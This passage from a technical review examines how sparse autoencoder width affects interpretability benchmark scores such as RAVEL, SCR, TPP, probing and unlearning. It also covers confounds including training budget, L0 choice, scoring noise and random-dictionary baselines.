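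RAVEL scores thus rise with width in a design without nested training, while SCR scores fall in most such designs. Differences in procedure could explain this. SCR allows 20 latents, whereas SAEBench's version of RAVEL has no fixed limit and trains a mask on 7,000 labelled examples to choose which latents to copy. If a wider SAE splits "country" into many latents, the mask can select all of them. RAVEL also leaves out the reconstruction error that SCR adds back, because including it lowered the scores. The model therefore receives only the SAE's reconstruction, so a wider SAE can score higher just by reconstructing better, even if its latents separate facts no more cleanly.

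It is less clear which design does best. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL at 65k latents, but in Vafaii and colleagues' results, shown in the table, BatchTopK is slightly ahead at every width above 16k. Vafaii and colleagues used a tenth as much training data, rescaled the activations beforehand and chose different nested levels, any of which could explain the disagreement.

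### Making a model forget

The unlearning evaluation tests whether editing an SAE's latents can suppress dangerous knowledge without harming other knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues look for latents that fire often on biology texts related to weapons and rarely on Wikipedia articles. They pick 10 or 20 of these and set each one to a large negative value whenever it fires. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history. They try several settings, keep those that preserve at least 99% accuracy on the unrelated questions, and report the lowest biology accuracy among those.

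The method comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), which found that setting latents to zero had little effect and that negative values were necessary. For example, if ten latents fire together and each adds 1 unit of the same direction, zeroing one of them still leaves 9 units, but setting it to −9 cancels the other nine. An edit with negative values can therefore work through a few latents even when a wide SAE has spread a concept over many, so splitting should harm it less than it harms SCR. But a large negative value also pushes the activation somewhere it would not normally go, and the study found side effects at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method without SAEs.

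Unlearning performance shows no clear trend with SAE width. The original study suggested that the more specific latents of wider SAEs might help, but left the question to future work. Karvonen and colleagues found that layer mattered far more than width in Gemma Scope. Unlearning worked best at earlier layers, and at the last layer tested in each model the scores were close to zero at every width. A small effect of width would also be hard to detect in Gemma 2 2B, because the model lacked the knowledge needed for all but one of the existing unlearning tests.

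### When a probe and an ablation disagree

Sparse probing scores changed little from 4k to 65k latents, while SCR fell in most designs. These results are compatible because a latent can stay just as useful for detecting a concept while becoming much less useful for removing it. For example, a narrow SAE might have one latent that fires on every French text and carries the whole French direction, while a wider SAE has ten that all fire on every French text and each carry a tenth of the direction. A probe on any one of the ten would still classify every text correctly, but zeroing that latent would remove only 10% of the direction.

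A good detector may also have no effect on the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example with two quantities that are always equal on ordinary text. The model's output depends only on the second, so changing the first does nothing, even though a probe on the first predicts the output perfectly. Telling the two apart requires an intervention or knowledge of how the model uses each one.

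They found a similar case in Gemma 2 9B. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents with a feature-importance method based on how activations vary with the answer across prompts. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, even though it altered the activation four times as much as zeroing the latent ranked 23rd. Zeroing the lower-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been suppressing the answer. The researchers chose this example after seeing their main results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

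For that, they tested one SAE on each of four models: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included recalling facts, simple arithmetic and continuing a pattern. They compared the effect of zeroing a latent with two predictions. One came from a linear probe. The other came from the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes as the activation changes. If a latent fires with strength z and has the decoder direction d, zeroing it should change the log-probability by about

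−z(d · g)

added up over all the positions where it fires. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every latent at once.

The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect, depending on the model, compared with only 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe reads only the last position in the prompt, so it predicts no change for a latent that fires only on earlier words. For about 30% to 37% of the selected latents in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted an effect close to zero but the gradient did not. Probes that averaged over positions avoided most of these errors but still overestimated the effects.

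The gradient also has limits, because it describes small changes. It still predicted the effect well when the researchers added a latent's direction at up to its highest observed strength. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. The large negative values used in unlearning may be outside the range where such predictions work.

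SCR and TPP zero latents, then measure the result with a probe on the edited activation, without running the rest of the model. A lower score therefore shows that zeroing the chosen latents removes less of the information the probe uses, or removes other information with it. This does not necessarily mean that the model's output has become harder to change. RAVEL and ablation sparsity do measure the model's output, and both generally improved with width, though neither limits the user to a small set of latents for a whole concept.

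To edit a model, it is therefore better to choose latents by their estimated effect than by how well they detect the concept. Guo and colleagues found that, on prompts not used for the selection, zeroing up to ten latents chosen by gradient changed the answer more than zeroing those chosen by correlation or by probe, in every combination of model and task. The comparison measured only the effect on the intended answer, so it does not show whether choosing by gradient also caused fewer side effects. Splitting and absorption could widen the gap between choosing by effect and choosing by detection, because they spread a concept over latents that tend to fire together. Testing that would require the same comparison on SAEs of several widths for one model.

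## Noise, training budget and other causes of apparent trends

SAEs of different widths usually differ in other ways too. A wide SAE may have had too little training or an L0 that doesn't suit it. The score used to compare it with a narrow SAE may also be noisy or a poor measure of feature quality. Any of these problems can create a false trend with width or hide a real one.

### Equal training at unequal widths

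Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE in the SAEBench suite on 500 million tokens, but wider SAEs need more tokens to converge. When Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 until the reconstruction error levelled off, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.6, where n is the number of latents. By that rule, an SAE with 65k latents needs about 5.3 times as many tokens as one with 4k (16^0.6). On GPT-4 the exponent was 0.65, which gives a factor of 6.1.

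These exponents are rough because the individual fits were noisy. Gao and colleagues tried only a few widely spaced learning rates, and the number of tokens depends on the learning rate. They also point out that the rule must fail at some width, because the number of tokens grows more slowly than the dictionary and the average latent would eventually receive almost no training signal. The rule also describes when the error stops falling, and the latents may stop changing at a different time.

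The amount of training per latent is easier to compare. With T training tokens, the average latent fires on T × L0 / n of them. At an L0 of 80, this gives:

| SAE | Training tokens | Tokens on which the average latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, 4k | 0.5 billion | 9.8 million |
| SAEBench, 16k | 0.5 billion | 2.4 million |
| SAEBench, 65k | 0.5 billion | 0.6 million |
| Gemma Scope, 16k | 4 billion | 19.5 million |
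| Gemma Scope, 65k | 8 billion | 9.8 million |
| Gemma Scope, 1M | 16 billion | 1.2 million |

Gemma Scope's 1M SAE had twice as many training tokens per latent as SAEBench's 65k SAE. Gemma Scope doubled the training tokens between 16k and 65k, close to the factor of 2.3 required by the n^0.6 rule, so short training is unlikely to explain the rise in absorption between those two widths. Between 16k and 1M, the rule requires 12 times as many tokens, but Gemma Scope used only four times as many.

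Other studies depart further from the rule. Leask and colleagues used 300 million tokens at every width from 768 to 98,304, although the rule implies an 18-fold increase over that range. Poorly trained latents are less likely to resemble anything in a narrower SAE, so undertraining the wider SAEs could inflate the share of latents counted as novel. Vafaii and colleagues trained each SAE on 50 million tokens at widths up to 524k, where the rule implies eight times as many tokens as at 16k. Their BatchTopK scores on RAVEL stopped rising after 131k latents, which might only mean that the widest SAE needed more training. Their Matryoshka SAEs also differed in design, because the levels were 4,096, 16,384 and the full width, which gave the 16k SAE two levels and the wider ones three.

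The learning rate can also favour some widths over others. Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate at which training still converged fell as 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, which is a fourfold drop from 4k to 65k latents. SAEBench and Gemma Scope each used the same learning rate for all widths. SAEBench lowered its rate to zero over the last fifth of training, which should reduce the problem.

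### Which way short training biases each measure

If a measure improves during training, a wide SAE that stopped too early will score too low on it. Chanin tracked most of SAEBench's measures through training in an audit published in May 2026, and the results indicate the likely direction of the bias:

| Measure | Change during training | Likely effect of giving all widths the same tokens |
|---|---|---|
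| Reconstruction | Improves | Understates the improvement with width |
| Autointerpretability | Improves | Understates the improvement with width |
| RAVEL | Improves | Understates the improvement with width |
| Sparse probing | Improves | Could hide an improvement with width |
| TPP, up to 20 latents | Mostly improves | Could exaggerate the decline with width |
| TPP, 50 latents or more | Worsens | Understates the decline with width |
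| SCR, BatchTopK SAEs | Worsens | Understates the decline with width |
| Absorption | Not tracked | Unclear |

Stopping training early could bias a wide SAE's measured absorption in either direction. Latents for rare words take longer to train, so the SAE might have fewer specific latents to absorb general ones. But its general latents might also be less reliable, which could raise measured absorption.

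The bias is probably small within the SAEBench suite. Karvonen and colleagues scored their 16k TopK and L1 SAEs at several points in training and found that many measures had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens. By the n^0.6 rule, an SAE with 65k latents would reach the same stage after about 115 million tokens, far fewer than the 500 million it was trained on. They caution that small gains in a score can reflect large changes in the latents, and that larger dictionaries may be worth training for longer.

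### Whether the same L0 suits every width

Comparing SAEs at the same L0 controls for sparsity, but an L0 that is right for one width may be so low for a wider SAE that its latents mix correlated features.

How many more active latents a wider SAE needs depends on how common the added features are. If an SAE has one latent for each of the n most common features, the L0 it needs is the sum of their frequencies:

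p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Suppose the frequency of the i-th feature falls as i^−1.5. Each doubling of the width then adds about 30% less to the required L0 than the one before, so beyond a certain width the required L0 barely changes. If the frequency falls only as i^−0.5, each doubling adds about 40% more than the one before, and the required L0 doubles whenever the width quadruples. In that case, if an L0 of 40 is right for an SAE with 4k latents, one with 65k latents would need an L0 of about 160.

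Real dictionaries also split and absorb features as they grow, rather than only adding new ones in order. Splitting a latent into several that never fire together leaves L0 unchanged, and absorption lowers it. In the L1 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained with a constant penalty, L0 levelled off as the dictionary grew. This doesn't prove that the same L0 was right at every width, because an L1 penalty favours absorption.

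Researchers could match SAEs by reconstruction error instead, but this would make the comparison far less equal in sparsity. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the error as

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

By this formula, an SAE with 16k latents and a k of 64 has an error of about 0.47. An SAE with 65k latents reaches the same error with a k of about 24, and one with 1M latents reaches it with a k of about 8. Low L0 increases absorption, so wide SAEs would show much more of it if they were matched by error instead of L0. Comparing SAEs at equal L0 therefore gives a more cautious estimate of how much absorption rises with width.

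Even when the true features are known, the best L0 depends on the measure. Chanin trained SAEs with L0 values from 15 to 45 on artificial activations in which an average of 34 features were active. As L0 rose, the F1 between latents and true features fell steadily in four of the five SAE designs, but in Matryoshka SAEs it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. The similarity between decoder directions and true features held steady or rose slightly. A higher L0 makes latents fire when their features are absent, which lowers F1 without necessarily making their directions less accurate.

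Plotting score against L0 for each width gives a more reliable comparison. If the curve for the wider SAEs is lower throughout, the choice of L0 cannot explain the difference. If the curves cross, as they do for the Gemma Scope probing scores, the effect of width depends on L0.

Averaging over a range of L0 can also create apparent trends. SAEBench's main comparison of widths averages all SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, which should include those with targets of 40, 80 and 160. But in designs that control sparsity with a penalty, the actual L0 can miss its target. If the SAE with a target of 40 ends up at 38, it is excluded, and the group's average L0 rises from about 93 to 120. The score may then change even if width has no effect. TopK designs largely avoid this problem.

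### Differences between layers and models

In SAEBench's own SAEs, the measures that rely on labelled concepts follow different patterns in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, although reconstruction follows a similar pattern in both.

The suite covers one layer of each model, about 46% of the way through Gemma 2 2B and 67% of the way through Pythia. This difference in depth alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues also scored Gemma Scope SAEs at three layers of each Gemma 2 model, from about a fifth to three quarters of the way through, and report the same main trends with width for both models, although the scores varied a lot between layers.

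Pythia may represent the tested concepts too weakly, but the same number of latents may also have a different effect in a small model. A dictionary of 65k latents has 85 per dimension of Pythia's activations and 28 per dimension of Gemma 2 2B's. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same k, larger language models need more latents to reach the same error. If quality depends on the dictionary's size relative to the model, 65k latents could be too many for Pythia and too few for Gemma.

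This matters for the GPT-2 grid because its measures of feature quality all come from one layer of a model about as small as Pythia-160M. One-latent probing scores generally improved with width on that grid but changed little in SAEBench's Gemma SAEs. The two tests used different models, SAEs, tasks and scoring, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Gao and colleagues call their probing measure "quite noisy", even though it covers 61 tasks.

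### How large a difference has to be

Scoring the same SAE twice can give two different results, because the tests choose texts, latents and training examples at random. To measure this noise, Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times on each of six tests. It has 65k latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two single scores that counts as reliable at the 95% level is

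2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor √2 allows for noise in both scores, and 2.776 comes from the t-distribution because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

Chanin repeated the test on a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents from the same layer. The table gives the smallest reliable differences for the 65k SAE and the average scores of both SAEs.

| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | 16k | 65k | Change |
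|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks, one latent | 0.004 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.000 |
| Probing, 113 tasks, five latents | 0.008 | 0.806 | 0.800 | −0.006 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.004 | 0.696 | 0.706 | +0.010 |
| SAEBench probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.756 | 0.722 | −0.034 |
| SAEBench probing, five latents | 0.012 | 0.871 | 0.852 | −0.019 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.016 | 0.820 | 0.839 | +0.019 |
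| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.287 | 0.174 | −0.113 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.086 | 0.302 | 0.351 | +0.049 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.083 | 0.138 | 0.094 | −0.044 |

Suppose a study scores two SAEs of different widths once each and finds a gap of 0.02. That gap is larger than scoring noise would usually produce for autointerpretability, where the threshold is 0.016, but not for SAEBench's one-latent probing (0.035) or SCR with 10 latents (0.031). A gap of 0.02 on the 113 probing tasks would be large.

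Scoring each SAE five times lowers the threshold to about 1.46s by the formula in Chanin's appendix, although the text rounds it to 1.0s. The gap of 0.02 would then be reliable on all these measures except TPP with 50 latents and SCR with 500. Each average in the table comes from five scores, and every nonzero change exceeds the lower threshold for its measure, though the change in SCR with 500 latents only just does.

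The two SAEs therefore differ, but width may not be the reason. There is only one SAE at each width, the wider one was trained on twice as many tokens, and their L0 values may not match. The one-latent probing score is unchanged on 113 tasks but falls by 0.034 on SAEBench's smaller set, so the choice of tasks can matter more than scoring noise.

Differences between training runs add further noise. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in how many nested levels each training step used, with three random seeds for each version. For SAEBench's one-latent probing, the seed accounted for 71% of the variance in scores and the version for only 5%. For SCR with 10 latents, the figures were 45% and 9%. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the versions: four basic measures of reconstruction and live latents, two scores on the 113 probing tasks, and RAVEL disentanglement.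 The thresholds in the table are therefore minimums, and researchers need several SAEs at each width to attribute a small gap to width.

### Measures that get worse as SAEs improve

A precise measure can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this by following two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, autointerpretability and RAVEL disentanglement improved throughout, but SCR and TPP often did not. With 10 latents zeroed, the SCR scores of the BatchTopK SAEs fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. With 500 latents zeroed, both SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs, so ranking SAEs by these scores would favour one that had barely trained.

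The most direct check uses SynthSAEBench, the artificial activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from 16,384 known features. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees in which each parent has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time. The other 5,504 have no parents or children. Some features are far more common than others.

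For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, in five designs at seven L0 values each, and built artificial versions of three tests. One is a probing task, which tests whether a particular feature is active. The audit could not include the autointerpretability and RAVEL tests because they need real text or a real language model. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the SAEs matched a ranking by how similar their decoder directions were to the true features. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none, and −1 is a reversed ranking.

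| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracked quality reasonably well, but almost every SAE scored above 99% with 16 latents, which leaves little room to separate good SAEs from excellent ones. TPP with 10 latents was unrelated to quality. It agreed better on features too rare for the SAE to have learned, which suggests that TPP responds to mixtures of features.

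SCR with 10 latents looks acceptable in the table, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on it than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the 4,096 most common true features. A likely reason is that SCR zeroes a fixed number of latents. If one latent carries all of an unwanted concept, zeroing ten also removes nine others, some of which may carry the concept that the test is meant to preserve. Zeroing 500 would do much more damage. SCR's agreement with quality also depended on the data, ranging from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic model.

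Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP at all. But the audit tests the measures without testing how scores change with width, since every synthetic SAE had 4,096 latents and every SAE in the training experiments had 32,768.

### How much evidence of decline remains

The falls in SCR and TPP with width are now weak evidence that features get worse. In Gemma Scope, part of the fall could come from longer training, because the 65k SAE trained on 4 billion more tokens than the 16k one. With 20 latents zeroed, SCR was 0.363 for the 16k SAE and 0.263 for the 65k SAE, a gap of 0.10. In Chanin's training experiment, the same score fell by 0.065 to 0.070 per billion tokens in BatchTopK SAEs, or by about 0.09 to 0.10 over the last 1.4 billion. The SAEs in the two studies have different designs, so the comparison only shows that the training effect is large enough to matter.

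Longer training cannot explain the fall in SCR within the SAEBench suite, because every SAE was trained on the same number of tokens. The audit's scores support the explanation that the same concept takes more latents in a wider SAE, rather than the features being worse. Zeroing 5 latents in the 16k SAE gave an SCR score of 0.215, while zeroing four times as many in the 65k SAE gave 0.263. This comparison covers only one pair of SAEs.

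The evidence on absorption doesn't depend on SCR or TPP. Chanin left the absorption metric out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality, so the audit isn't evidence for or against it and gives no noise threshold for it. But ablations and artificial data both support it independently. Karvonen and colleagues also describe the differences in absorption between designs as clear and substantial, despite the noise in other tests.

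SynthSAEBench could be used to test the effect of width directly, but its published experiments vary the data instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than the model has features. When they changed the number of dimensions in the activations, they scaled the amount of training with an exponent of 0.6, the value Gao and colleagues found for width.

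The same adjustment would allow a fair test of width. An SAE with 16,384 latents, enough for every feature, would need about 460 million training samples instead of the usual 200 million. Training at the standard size takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU, so researchers could train several SAEs at each width. They could then see whether the wider SAE finds the missing features and whether its general latents fail to fire in cases where specific ones fire instead.

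### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), cited by Chanin, Korznikov and colleagues report that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on autointerpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. If so, a wider SAE could score higher on one of these measures without having learned better features.

Chanin's own control gave a different result. It used a Gemma Scope SAE with random weights and a single threshold set to keep L0 at about 125. A second control kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each latent added another latent's direction. The tests were smaller than usual, so the scores are comparable only within this table.

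| Test | Trained SAE | Random weights | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.857 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.291 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The random SAE did worse on every test, including the 113 probing tasks. The two studies may not conflict, because a baseline can be only partly random. Chanin's control had no trained weights, so it was easy to beat.

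Even this control reached 74% accuracy in probing, so most of a good probing score can come from having many directions to choose from. Its autointerpretability score was close to the 71% that a judge gets by predicting that a latent never fires. The rise from 82.0% to 83.9% between the 16k and 65k SAEs increases the margin over that 71% baseline by nearly a fifth.

Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or autointerpretability results because those tests use only the encoder. An SAE could therefore improve on both tests as it gets wider while its decoder directions become more mixed.

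Chanin ran these controls at only one width, 16k. A wider random dictionary also offers more latents to choose from, so its probing score may rise too. To find out how much of a trend comes from learning, researchers would need to measure the gap between trained and random SAEs at each width and compare those gaps.
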